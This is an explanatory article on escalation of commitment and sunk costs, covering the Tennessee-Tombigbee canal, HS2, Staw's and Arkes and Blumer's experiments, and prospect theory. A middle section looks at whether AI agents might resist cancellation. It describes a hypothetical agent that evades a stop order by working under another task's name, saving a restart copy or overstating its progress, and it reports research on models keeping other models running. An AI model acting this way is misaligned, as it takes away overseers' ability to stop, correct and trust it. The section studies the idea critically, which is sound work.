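# Escalation of commitment in human projects as evidence about AI agents' resistance to cancellation

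## What escalation of commitment is, and how it is used as an argument about AI agents

Escalation of commitment means continuing to put resources into a failing course of action because of earlier decisions or spending. Organisational researchers have studied it since the 1970s. One early example is the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a 234-mile canal through Mississippi and Alabama that gives barges on the Tennessee River a short route to the Gulf of Mexico. In 1970 the expected cost was $323 million. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway*, the cost had reached almost $2 billion by completion in 1984. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the project, had predicted 27 million tons of freight in the first year, but traffic has peaked at about 8 million tons a year.

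Congress had a chance to stop in 1981. In GAO's *To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway?* (1981), auditors at the US General Accounting Office reported that the canal was 53 per cent complete, that about $1.1 billion was gone, and that halting would save more than $600 million. That November two senators defended the project by pointing to the money already in it. Senator Denton said that to terminate it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". The psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, put both senators' words at the head of their paper as specimens of a mistake. The $1.1 billion was gone whichever way Congress voted, so it could not be a reason to vote either way. (The auditors came close to the same slip. They asked whether saving $600 million was worth the almost total loss of the $1.1 billion.)

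It is harder to say whether the mistake explains what Congress did. The Corps estimated in 1981 that the remaining benefits were three times the remaining costs, and anyone who believed that had a good reason to finish. The forecast was shaky. GAO checked 17 of the largest freight flows behind it, worth $77.5 million a year in expected benefits, and found that flows worth $59.6 million had not appeared, though it also expected some coal traffic that the forecast had left out. Local politics is another possible explanation. The economist Watkins, in *The Tennessee Tombigbee Waterway Project*, points out that Senator John Stennis of Mississippi chaired the subcommittee that recommended the Corps's budget, and that the whole country paid for a canal that benefited a few districts. Arkes and Blumer themselves acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives. Over-optimism, local interest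 and reluctance to write off a loss would each have led Congress to finish the canal, and a single case is not enough to tell them apart.

### When carrying on is reasonable

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. A project's prospects are what continuing would still cost and what it could still bring. On the standard economic view, a sensible choice depends only on these prospects, so a project should continue only if the expected value of finishing it exceeds the remaining cost and beats the best alternative use of the resources. Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability, so a 30 per cent chance of a result worth 10 units has an expected value of 3.

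In symbols, let V be the expected value of finishing, C the remaining cost, and A the net gain from the best other use of the same resources. A is never below zero, because the owner can always keep the resources. Then continuing is right when

V − C > A

and the amount already spent does not appear.

Suppose a team has spent 8 units on a project, needs to spend 2 more to finish, and expects a result worth 3. If it has no better use for the 2 units, it should continue. The project will lose 7 units overall, but stopping now would lose 8. If finishing instead took 4 more units, the team should stop, because finishing would lose 9 units and stopping would still lose 8. In that case it should stop no matter how much it has already spent.

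People easily forget to consider other projects. If the 2 units in the first case could produce something worth 5 on another project, the team should switch, even though finishing would be worth more than the 2 units it takes. The essayist Gwern defines the fallacy through this comparison, as sticking with an option out of habit when another would yield the most from the next unit spent. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman advises managers to ask whether to continue or pursue something else, rather than whether to continue or quit.

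The British government made a calculation of this kind in May 2026 for High Speed Two, the railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) records that the programme had cost £46.8 billion by the end of March, including work on a northern section that the government has since cancelled, and that the expected total had risen to between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. Leaving out past spending, the Department for Transport estimated that the benefits of finishing were between 1.5 and 6.4 times the remaining cost. Had the department known today's costs when work began in 2020, the ratio would have been between 0.3 and 0.4, which it classes as poor value. Both figures can be right, because so much of the money has already been spent that the railway may be worth finishing even if it should never have been started. The estimates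 are rough, and the government relied only on advice that the ratio for finishing was above 1.5.

The railway case also shows that stopping can cost money, which the simple example leaves out. The department counted the expense of cancellation, such as making land safe again, as a cost that finishing would avoid. If K is the cost of stopping, the condition becomes V − C > A − K. Take the team with 4 units still to pay for a result worth 3, and suppose that closing the project down would cost 2. Finishing would lose 1 unit and stopping would lose 2, so the team should finish after all. Past spending still doesn't count, but closing-down costs do because they lie in the future and are part of the project's prospects.

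### The test for escalation

Large projects make escalation look more common than it may be. As spending grows, the remaining cost usually shrinks, so the prospects of finishing tend to improve. A manager who would have dropped a project at 10 per cent but insists on completing it at 90 per cent may be judging the prospects correctly. A researcher testing for escalation has to hold the prospects fixed and vary only the amount spent.

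| Already spent | Still to pay | Expected value of finishing | Right choice, with no better use and no cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Go ahead |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | Go ahead |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Stop |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Stop |

Someone who follows the rule gives the same answer in the last two rows. Someone who refuses to spend 4 units on a result worth 3 when starting fresh, but does so after already spending 8, is escalating. The sunk-cost effect is the extra willingness to continue, measured across a group of people, when more has already been spent. Arkes and Blumer illustrate it with two friends who have tickets to a football game in a blizzard. The friend who paid $12 for his ticket wants to go, while the one who got his free wants to stay at home, even though the game and the weather are the same for both. Arkes and Blumer also ran controlled comparisons of this type with students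 and theatre subscribers.

Barry Staw's experiment, published in 1976, launched the field. It focused on whether people were personally responsible for the earlier decision, so the definition of escalation covers past decisions as well as past spending. The finding is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, one with a mixed outcome and one that failed.

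### Persisting, and resisting a stop

In all these examples, the person who could stop the project is the one deciding whether to continue it. Persistence here means choosing to continue when the choice is one's own. Resistance to cancellation means acting to prevent, delay or evade a stop ordered by someone else entitled to order it.

The continue-or-stop rule is enough to judge persistence, but judging resistance also requires asking who gets to decide. Even if a board cancels a project it ought to finish, the project's manager has no right to carry on in secret. A manager who argues hard against the order and then complies has not resisted in this sense.

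When President Carter tried to cancel the canal, its supporters in Congress defeated him. That was not resistance to cancellation, since Congress controlled the money and was entitled to decide. The Corps's conduct in 1975 was closer to it. In three congressional hearings between February and July, the Corps gave the cost as $815 million, although its own estimates from the first half of that year ranged from $1.23 billion to $1.4 billion. GAO thought the Corps had had ample opportunity to say that the cost would pass $1 billion. Congress had not ordered the project stopped, so the Corps had no order to resist, and it may have had other reasons for its silence. Still, withholding unfavorable figures from the people who could end a project makes them less likely to end it.

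### From people to AI agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. A language-model agent is such a model working towards a goal over many steps, using tools and a record of what it has done. At each step, the model receives the goal and the record so far and writes out a next action, such as a command to run or a file to change. Ordinary software then carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and starts the next step. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it until it is good at predicting, piece by piece, a large body of text written mostly by people. In post-training, they shape it into an assistant or agent, for instance by reinforcing answers that people rate highly and attempts that complete a task. The model normally stays fixed during a job, so the work an agent has already put into it can affect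 the next action only through the record and through the files and systems the agent has changed.

Suppose an agent has spent two days rewriting a company's billing software when the manager decides to buy a commercial package instead and tells the agent to stop. The agent might stop, perhaps after explaining why it thinks the purchase is a mistake. Or it might resist cancellation by continuing the work under another task's name, saving a copy from which to restart, or reporting that the job is nearer to completion than it is.

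The argument this reference examines starts from human escalation and ends with a forecast about agents like that one. It has five premises.

1. People responsible for a project persist more as their investment grows, with the prospects held fixed.
2. The same forces make them resist when someone else moves to cancel it.
3. Training on human text gives language models dispositions of this kind.
4. These dispositions survive post-training and show when the model acts as an agent.
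5. In an agent they would take the form of resisting cancellation.

The conclusion is that agents will resist cancellation more as their work accumulates.

Researchers have proposed parts of this argument. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, propose something close to the third premise, that models may inherit escalation of commitment along with other human biases because they learn from human-generated data. They tested the idea by having a model divide money between the divisions of a company, or advise on how to divide it, and the results depended heavily on the set-up. Nobody in those experiments ordered the model to stop anything. Research on shutdown, in turn, leaves out escalation of commitment. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into models that act to keep other models running. One explanation in the article was that the models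 reproduce patterns from human data, in which people protect those they care about. That explanation concerns loyalty to others, not accumulated work. Neither line of research is enough on its own to support the argument's conclusion.

The five premises also all have to be true. A reader who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). The second premise is easy to overlook. Persisting and resisting may be different attitudes, even though they feel like one attitude at different strengths. A manager who would willingly vote to spend another million on a failing product may close it the same afternoon if the board says so.

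The argument's conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. Post-training that reinforces completed tasks might produce agents that work around an order to stop, even if they learned no such tendency from human text. In that case, evidence about canals and theatre tickets would not explain the behaviour, and a developer who wanted to remove it would need to look at the task training.

The escalation argument predicts that an agent will resist a stop more strongly the more work it has already done. An agent that resists as strongly after ten steps as after a thousand does not support this prediction. Stronger resistance late in a job is not quite enough to support it either, because there is usually little left to do by then, and finishing may well be the better choice even if the work already done is ignored. A proper test would give agents the same remaining work, the same expected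 result and the same order to stop, and vary only the amount of work already done.

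## Justifying an earlier decision to oneself and to others

The oldest explanation of escalation is self-justification, which means that people persist to show themselves or others that an earlier decision was right. Suppose a manager funds one of two new products, and its sales fall for two years. The manager takes some pride in judging products well, and the falling sales cast doubt on that judgment. Dropping the product would mean admitting that the choice was wrong. Funding it again puts off the admission, and the choice may still look right if sales recover. The falling sales therefore give the manager a motive to invest more, even though they make the product a worse investment. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) describe the same sequence in *Vicarious Entrapment* and trace it to people's wish to see themselves in a good light.

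On this account, a manager's commitment to a project depends on whether they made the original decision to invest in it. They might cling to a small investment of their own and feel no attachment to a much larger one made by a stranger. The first premise of the argument about AI agents is instead about the size of the investment. The account supports that premise only if admitting a larger loss means admitting a larger mistake.

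### Cognitive dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the underlying idea in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash, such as "I smoke" and "smoking will kill me". People try to get rid of it, usually by changing whichever thought is easier to change. A smoker who can't stop may decide that the medical evidence is weak.

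Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested the theory in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid some students $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie gave an average of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie, but that students who had lied for $1 could ease their discomfort only by coming to believe that the tasks had been fun.

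Staw applied this to investment. According to *The psychology of project termination* (Meyer, 2013), he drew on later dissonance research in which it mattered that the person had committed to something hard to change and felt personally responsible for the result. Festinger's students could not take back the lie, so they changed their minds about the pegs. Staw added that a manager can instead spend more to try to make the decision come good. Dissonance theory alone doesn't imply that people will choose to spend more, because the manager could feel better without spending anything, by blaming the market or deciding that the product never mattered much.

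Researchers have also become less sure about the role of choice in dissonance. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They found that writing an essay against one's own opinion shifted that opinion, compared with writing about something neutral. But people who felt free to refuse shifted no more than people who had little choice. This is a problem for the self-justification explanation, which depends on people feeling that the decision was their own.

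### Staw's experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial head of a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million of extra research money for one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, and the students had ten years of financial figures to consult. Half of them chose the division themselves. To emphasize that the choice was theirs, they wrote a short justification and put their names on the case materials. The other half read that a previous financial officer had already chosen.

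The story then moved forward five years, from 1967 to 1972. Half the students in each group learned that the division that got the extra money had recovered while the other had declined. The rest learned the opposite. Every student then split $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion, and Staw recorded how much went to the division that had received the earlier $10 million.

| Average given to the division chosen first | It had done well | It had done badly |
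|---|---|---|
| The student made the first decision | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Someone else made the first decision | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

An even split would have given each division $10 million. Three of the four groups gave the original division a little less than that. The fourth group, students whose own choice had turned out badly, gave it about 65 per cent of the money.

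Responsibility for the first decision added $0.83 million after a good outcome and $3.64 million after a bad one. The $2.81 million difference is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of responsibility depends on the outcome. Self-justification predicts a larger effect after a bad outcome, because people don't need to justify a decision that worked.

Within each column, the two groups saw the same figures, so the division's prospects can't explain the gap between them. The amount already spent can't explain it either, since it was $10 million for everyone. The experiment is evidence of escalation, but it doesn't measure a sunk-cost effect, because that amount didn't vary. We can't tell from it whether people who had lost $50 million would have invested more than people who had lost $10 million.

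The students' earlier preferences could also explain the result. A student who picked Consumer Products presumably thought its figures looked better, while one who inherited that choice may have preferred Industrial Products from the start. When the bad news arrives, the first student still has some reason to believe in Consumer Products, but the second may never have believed in it. *Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) made this argument and reported experiments in which earlier preferences could account for the effect of responsibility. One difficulty is that a lasting preference should also show after good news, where Staw found only a small gap between the two groups.

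In *Escalation*, Staw and Fox (1977) had people make a series of allocations to a course of action that kept failing. Those responsible for the original choice invested heavily at first and then pulled back, so responsibility made less difference over time. If each further loss had added to the need for justification, the gap between them and the other participants should have widened. At least in this experiment, people seem to have been willing to give their decision one more chance, but less willing to keep investing as the failures continued.

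### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments with Staw's materials have often come out differently. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) used only his most striking condition, in which participants were responsible for a choice that had gone badly, and found no escalation. Participants who tend to dwell on threatening information cut the failing division's share, as did those who see events as mostly outside their control. Participants who tend to push threatening information away, and those who feel in control of events, split the money about evenly, which still gave the failing division much less than the 65 per cent it received in Staw's experiment. People who avoid bad news may have taken less notice of it here.

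Białek and colleagues (2021) ran the failed replication listed in FORRT's atlas, giving 365 people a Polish translation of Staw's case. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and who had made the first decision made no detectable difference. By contrast, Staw's students gave more to the original division after bad news, even when someone else had chosen it. Białek and colleagues left out the written justification because writing about a choice also helps people remember the material, which could have its own effect. But if people defend a decision harder after writing down their reasons, the omission may have removed part of the cause of escalation.

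Other results are kinder to Staw. In a simulation with 285 business people from executive programmes, who took a failing new product through three stages of development, willingness to continue was generally higher among those with high personal responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) describes a test with 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation, although escalation also occurred without them. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. It found partial support for the effect of responsibility. (Barkett and colleagues have put the same two decisions to a language model.)

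Meta-analyses, which pool many such experiments, do find that responsibility raises commitment on average. The effect is probably real in some settings, but we shouldn't expect a gap as large as Staw's every time a person has made a bad choice.

### Answering to other people

Staw's students had hardly anyone to impress, whereas a working manager has a board, rivals for promotion, and colleagues who predicted that the project would fail. In *The Trapped Administrator*, Fox and Staw (1979) simulated some of these pressures in the laboratory. They had business students play administrators whose policy was going badly, and varied the administrator's job security and how much resistance the policy had met within the organisation. Those with insecure jobs who had faced strong resistance committed the most to the failing policy.

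An administrator with an insecure job could lose it over a visible failure, and one who overrode objections would have to answer to the people who made them. Both pressures exist whatever the administrator privately thinks of the decision. Staw later distinguished between wanting to choose well from now on and wanting to look competent in choices already made. A manager who wants to look competent will sometimes make a worse choice as a result.

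Concern for appearances may also grow as a project ages. Meyer (2012), in *Project selection and termination*, cites 1982 research by Brockner and colleagues suggesting that economic considerations have more influence early on and saving face has more influence later. If this holds generally, people could persist more as their investment grows because they have been publicly committed for longer, even if the money already spent did not influence them.

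Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, turned the explanation into a test of remedies. If people escalate because they need to justify themselves, then reducing that need should make them readier to stop. They compared several techniques, and three worked best:

- making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker
- setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it
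- judging people on how they made the decision instead of on how it turned out

Setting minimum targets reduced escalation the most, according to Meyer's 2013 paper. A target fixed beforehand leaves less room to reinterpret poor results. General advice to be thorough by writing out each option's advantages and disadvantages helped less. Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need to be directed to the particular parts of the decision they are neglecting.

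The third technique depends on what a person has to answer for, which can be how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or how it was made (process accountability). Imagine that our manager must report to the board next year on whether the product made money. Stopping now guarantees a bad report, while continuing leaves some chance of a good one. If the board instead asks how the manager weighed the evidence, stopping is easy to defend, and the manager has to justify another year of funding. Simonson and Staw found that outcome accountability increased commitment, while process accountability reduced it.

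*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that making people answer for their decisions improves their thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They should not know the audience's views, because people who do tend to drift towards them. The audience should also be well informed, interested in both accuracy and the process of judgement, and have a legitimate reason for asking. People who learn that they must explain themselves after committing to a position mostly try to defend it. Someone in charge of a failing project has nearly always committed already, so a demand for reasons may come too late to improve their thinking, even when it concerns the process.

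The laboratory evidence for this has since weakened. In its entry for *Deescalation strategies*, the same replication atlas lists one failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) to repeat the accountability findings. The effects did not appear, even though they kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. The reasoning about the two boards still looks sound to me as a description of incentives, but it has much less experimental support than people who give management advice tend to assume.

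### Reputation and obligation

In *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, Mattei (2026) argues that social pressure shapes escalation of commitment more than any error in reasoning. Across three preregistered studies, people persisted to protect their reputation and relationships, especially when someone else had invested or when sticking to a plan showed reliability. Escalation weakened when there was no audience or obligation. Mattei also found that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed.

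The studies are "waste-free", meaning the person can put the earlier investment to some other use. Suppose a friend has spent a weekend preparing a garden bed for roses, but vegetables would now do better in it. The work is useful either way, so a dislike of waste gives no reason to insist on roses. If people still lean towards roses, something other than a dislike of waste must explain it.

In a related preprint, Mattei and Michael ran four experiments of this type with 1,481 participants. Another person's effort increased escalation even though none of it would go to waste, and in one experiment it had more influence than the participant's own effort. Self-justification does not easily explain the effect of another person's effort, because the participant had no earlier decision to defend. A further experiment pointed to social expectations, the sense that the other person is counting on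 the participant to continue.

Those experiments used hypothetical scenarios. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two experiments in which participants or their partners put in real effort. People persisted more after either they or their partner had worked on something. They also persisted more when they believed their partner could see their choice, though the researchers had not predicted this.

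People who expect to gain trust by persisting are often right. In one set of preregistered experiments, observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to decision-makers who had escalated. Yet the decision-makers escalated just as often in private as in public, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people escalate less when nobody is watching. They may have internalized other people's standards and applied them even when alone. If so, the reputational explanation is harder to separate from self-justification.

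Waste-free studies also don't measure how much of ordinary escalation is social. Because they remove the fear of waste by design, they can show that reputation and obligation are enough to make people persist. But when a company has really lost $10 million, the fear of waste may contribute too.

### A manager who inherits a failing project

Suppose the company now replaces the manager of the failing product. The successor has the same sales figures, forecasts and budget, and the company has lost the same amount of money. The explanations predict different behavior from the successor.

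| Explanation | Successor compared with the original manager | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Persists less | The successor has no earlier choice to defend |
| Sunk cost alone | Persists equally | The company has spent the same amount |
| Obligation to others | Persists equally, or more | Other people's effort still creates expectations |

Staw's experiment included this case, and students who had inherited a bad decision did give the division less money than those who had made it. Schoorman (1988), in *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals*, found a similar pattern among supervisors. Those who had helped hire an employee and had favoured the choice rated that employee higher than supervisors who had played no part in the hiring. Those who had taken part but opposed the choice gave lower ratings. The lower ratings fit self-justification, since a poor employee would prove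 the objector right, but they fit equally well if the objectors simply had a lower opinion of the employee.

*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) examined nine years of records from 132 California banks. When senior managers left, banks became more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. In a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for the same remedy, separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. He found no support for another common recommendation, lowering the risk that failure poses to the people in charge.

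But a new manager isn't always impartial. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia and colleagues found that people put more into a failing programme when they felt a psychological connection to the person who had started it, for instance after taking that person's point of view. A successor who trained under the old manager may therefore be a poor choice to end the project. Mattei and Michael's results raise a similar worry, because any successor inherits a team that has already put in years of effort.

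The successor's detachment may also wear off, because anyone who approves another year of funding will have to defend that decision if the year goes badly. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two experiments on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. In the first, they found no evidence that any reduction was stable over time. FORRT lists the study's outcome as mixed.

Sunk cost alone can't explain the drop in Staw's experiment or in the banks, though it could still affect both the original manager and the successor.

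### Persisting out of self-interest

Career incentives may also explain the bank study's findings. A new executive who writes off bad loans in the first year can blame the previous management, and will look better later if results improve from a lower base. The previous executive had no such opportunity, though both may have known which loans were bad.

The same could be true of a manager who refuses to stop. Suppose finishing a project costs 4 units and has a 20 per cent chance of producing something worth 15, for an expected value of 3. The company should stop, because finishing loses 1 unit on average. Now suppose the manager values their job at 10 units and will keep it only if the project succeeds. For the manager, continuing is worth 2 units on average and stopping is worth nothing. The manager would therefore continue even with no mistake about sunk costs and no need to feel competent.

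A manager's concern for their reputation can look exactly like a sunk-cost effect from outside. A manager who stops a project after spending $1 million may get a reprimand, while one who stops after spending $100 million may never run a project again. The manager's private reason to continue therefore grows with the amount spent, even if the project's prospects stay the same. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models a version of this. In the model, abandoning a project reveals something unfavourable about the manager's ability, so a manager who cares about reputation may rationally continue in order to hide it.

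There is some evidence that people persist with a decision they know was bad to hide the mistake from others. *The Good Wife?* reports experiments with married couples in rural Malawi, where wives regularly receive money from their husbands for household purchases. A wife who buys something that turns out to be of little use may get less money next time if her husband finds out. The paper proposed that wives would therefore keep using such goods more than was worthwhile, to hide the bad purchase, and the experiments supported this.

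Self-interest and self-justification predict different behavior when nobody will ever learn who made the decision. A manager protecting a career should then be willing to stop, while one protecting a self-image should still find it hard. Either motive could explain how Fox and Staw's insecure administrators behaved, although they were students playing a role and had no real jobs to lose. The students in Staw's original experiment were also role-playing, so the extra $3.64 million they allocated is difficult to explain as career protection unless they were behaving as they thought a manager would.

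## Sunk costs and nearness to completion

The first premise of the argument about AI agents is that people persist more after losing more. Staw's experiment did not settle whether this is true. Arkes and Blumer tested it by varying how much people had paid while trying to keep everything else the same.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

In 1982 Arkes and Blumer ran a field study at the ticket window of the Ohio University Theater. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket paid $15, $13 or $8, in an order randomised beforehand. Buyers learned of a discount only after asking, so the low prices can't have attracted people who cared less about theatre. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had come as couples, then counted the colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance.

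Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages ranged from 1.84 to 2.28, and the groups did not differ significantly.

This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the prices were assigned at random and people paid real money. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The $13 and $8 groups also attended almost equally often. If people were trying to get their money's worth, those who paid $5 more should have gone more often. Perhaps any discount made the ticket feel cheap.

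Arkes and Blumer got much larger differences from questionnaires. In one, students imagined being president of an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when a rival began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and far more economical. 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the research funds to finish their plane. Other students read that an employee had only just suggested using the last $1 million of research funds to build such a plane, when the rival's was already on sale. Only 10 of 60 said they would build it.

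The two stories behind the 85 and 17 per cent figures differ in more than the money already spent. In the first, about $1 million completes a plane that is already nine-tenths done. In the second, $1 million has to pay for the whole plane, which might be a worse one. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and gave the second story to another group with $10 million in place of $1 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. The change deals with the worry about a cheap plane, but students starting afresh now had to spend ten times as much as those who were nearly done, so this comparison doesn't isolate the money already spent either.

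Students with money already in the project were also more optimistic, rating its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, against 34 among those starting afresh. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or resulted from their decision to do so. In either case, a seven-point difference seems too small to explain the gap in willingness to continue.

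The effect doesn't depend on having made the original decision. When the story was about a company called Acme Airlines instead of the student's own, 37 of the 58 students asked about finishing the plane wanted to finish it, while 2 of the 37 asked about starting it wanted to start. Self-justification can't easily explain why people would finish another company's plane, though it may help explain why more of them would finish their own.

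Answers to the radar question also depend on how it describes the choice. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, gave people an updated version with half of a $10 million budget spent. Some read that the project would close unless they authorised the next year's money, and others read that it would continue unless they ordered a stop. In the first of four experiments, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. Both of Arkes and Blumer's stories ask whether to invest, so the framing probably doesn't explain the difference between them. But the result suggests that 85 per cent isn't a stable measure of how reluctant people are to abandon a project.

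A more serious problem is that Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip result may have little to do with sunk costs. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and could not return or resell either ticket. 33 of 61 chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer took as a sunk-cost effect. In a later version, students had won a free trip on the radio and could pick either one. They had spent nothing, but 44 of 86 still picked Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake. A simpler reading is that students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

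A question about two identical TV dinners avoids this difficulty, because price can't be a sign of quality. You buy one on sale for $3, then pay $5 for the other so that a friend can join you. The friend cancels when both are hot, and you can eat only one. Of 89 students asked which they would eat, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. About a quarter of the students based their choice on the past price, although they lost nothing by doing so.

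### Money spent and work done

Howard Garland (1990) varied the share of a project's budget that had already been spent. According to Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, he found that people's willingness to spend more rose linearly with that share. But on a project that is running to budget, a team that has spent 70 per cent of the money has also done about 70 per cent of the work, so people may have been responding to how close the project was to the end (the completion effect) rather than to the sunk cost.

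Suppose a project has a budget of 10 units and a result worth 4. A team that has spent 9 units and done nine-tenths of the work should finish, because the rest will cost only 1 more unit. Another team has also spent 9 units but done only three-tenths of the work. If the rest costs what the plan allowed, finishing will take 7 more units, so this team should stop. Progress matters because it reduces the remaining cost, and past spending is at best a rough guide to progress.

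An experimenter can separate the effects of sunk costs and nearness to completion by telling people both how much a project has spent and how much of it is complete. Conlon and Garland did this in 1993 with a research and development project, and concluded that information about completion seemed to affect continued investment more than information about spending. In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), they extended the work to experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion strongly affected their intentions to invest, and there was no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. Chang and Ho's *Judgment and Decision Making in Project Continuation* (2004) also found that 222 experienced managers were more inclined to continue the closer a project was to completion.

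These results count against the first premise. Managers may persist late in a project mainly because there is little left to do. Persisting for that reason can still be a mistake. Garland and Conlon suggest that finishing gradually replaces the goal the project was supposed to serve, such as making a profit. With only a month's work left, such a manager might complete a plane that nobody will buy. This would make people harder to stop near the end, but for a different reason from the one in the premise.

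Biologists had the same confusion about parental care. Robert Trivers argued in 1972 that parents protect offspring according to how much they have already invested in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that an older offspring also needs less care from now on, which is reason enough to favour it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, by Gwern, describes an experiment that separated these explanations. Researchers gave mother mice litters of four or eight pups, and removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before a male intruder arrived. Mothers who still had eight pups defended them more vigorously than mothers who had four. Mothers with four defended them equally vigorously whether they had spent the previous eight days caring for four pups or eight.

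Past spending does seem to matter in at least one setting where nothing is left to complete. *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*, from UNSW BusinessThink, describes Guenzel's study of 558 acquisitions by publicly held companies between 1980 and 2016. The sellers received a fixed number of the buyer's shares, so the price in dollars kept changing after the two sides agreed the terms. Guenzel found that buyers kept the business more often when they had ended up paying more, although on the standard economic view these price changes should not have affected whether they later sold it. The buyer already owned the whole business, so nearness to completion can't explain the result.

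In *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity*, Barsky and Zyphur (2016) propose that people's reasons for escalating depend on the kind of goal they pursue. This could help reconcile the acquisition study with Garland and Conlon's results, although the settings differ in many other ways.

### How prospect theory explains a sunk-cost effect

Arkes and Blumer draw on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A common version of the value function is

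v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent of 0.88 makes large amounts count for slightly less than their size, and 2.25 is the extra weight on losses.

The economist Richard Thaler used this idea to explain the two friends with football tickets. Suppose that sitting through the blizzard is as unpleasant as losing $12. For the friend with the free ticket, going brings a loss of $12, which feels like −20.0. The friend who paid $12 already feels −20.0, and going raises the total loss to $24, which feels like −36.9. The blizzard therefore adds only 16.9 to that friend's discomfort. If the game is worth 18 on the same scale, the friend who paid goes and the other stays home.

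The same reasoning applies to a project that needs another 20 units and will return 100 if it succeeds. Whatever has already been lost, a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, continues if the chance of success, p, is above 0.20, because the expected return, 100p, is then more than 20.

Now take someone who follows the value function and has not lost anything yet. Stopping leaves them at zero. Continuing leads to a gain of 80 if it works and a loss of 20 if it doesn't. They continue if

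p × 80^0.88 > (1 − p) × 2.25 × 20^0.88

or 47.3p > 31.4(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 0.40. They turn down many bets that are good on average because they are so averse to losing the 20.

Suppose instead that they have already lost 80 and still feel it as a loss. Stopping leaves them at −80, with a value of −106.4. Success brings them back to exactly zero, and failure takes them to −100, with a value of −129.5. They continue if

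−129.5(1 − p) > −106.4

which holds when p is above about 0.18. The calculation gives other thresholds for other past losses.

| Already lost | Chance of success above which the person continues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.19 |

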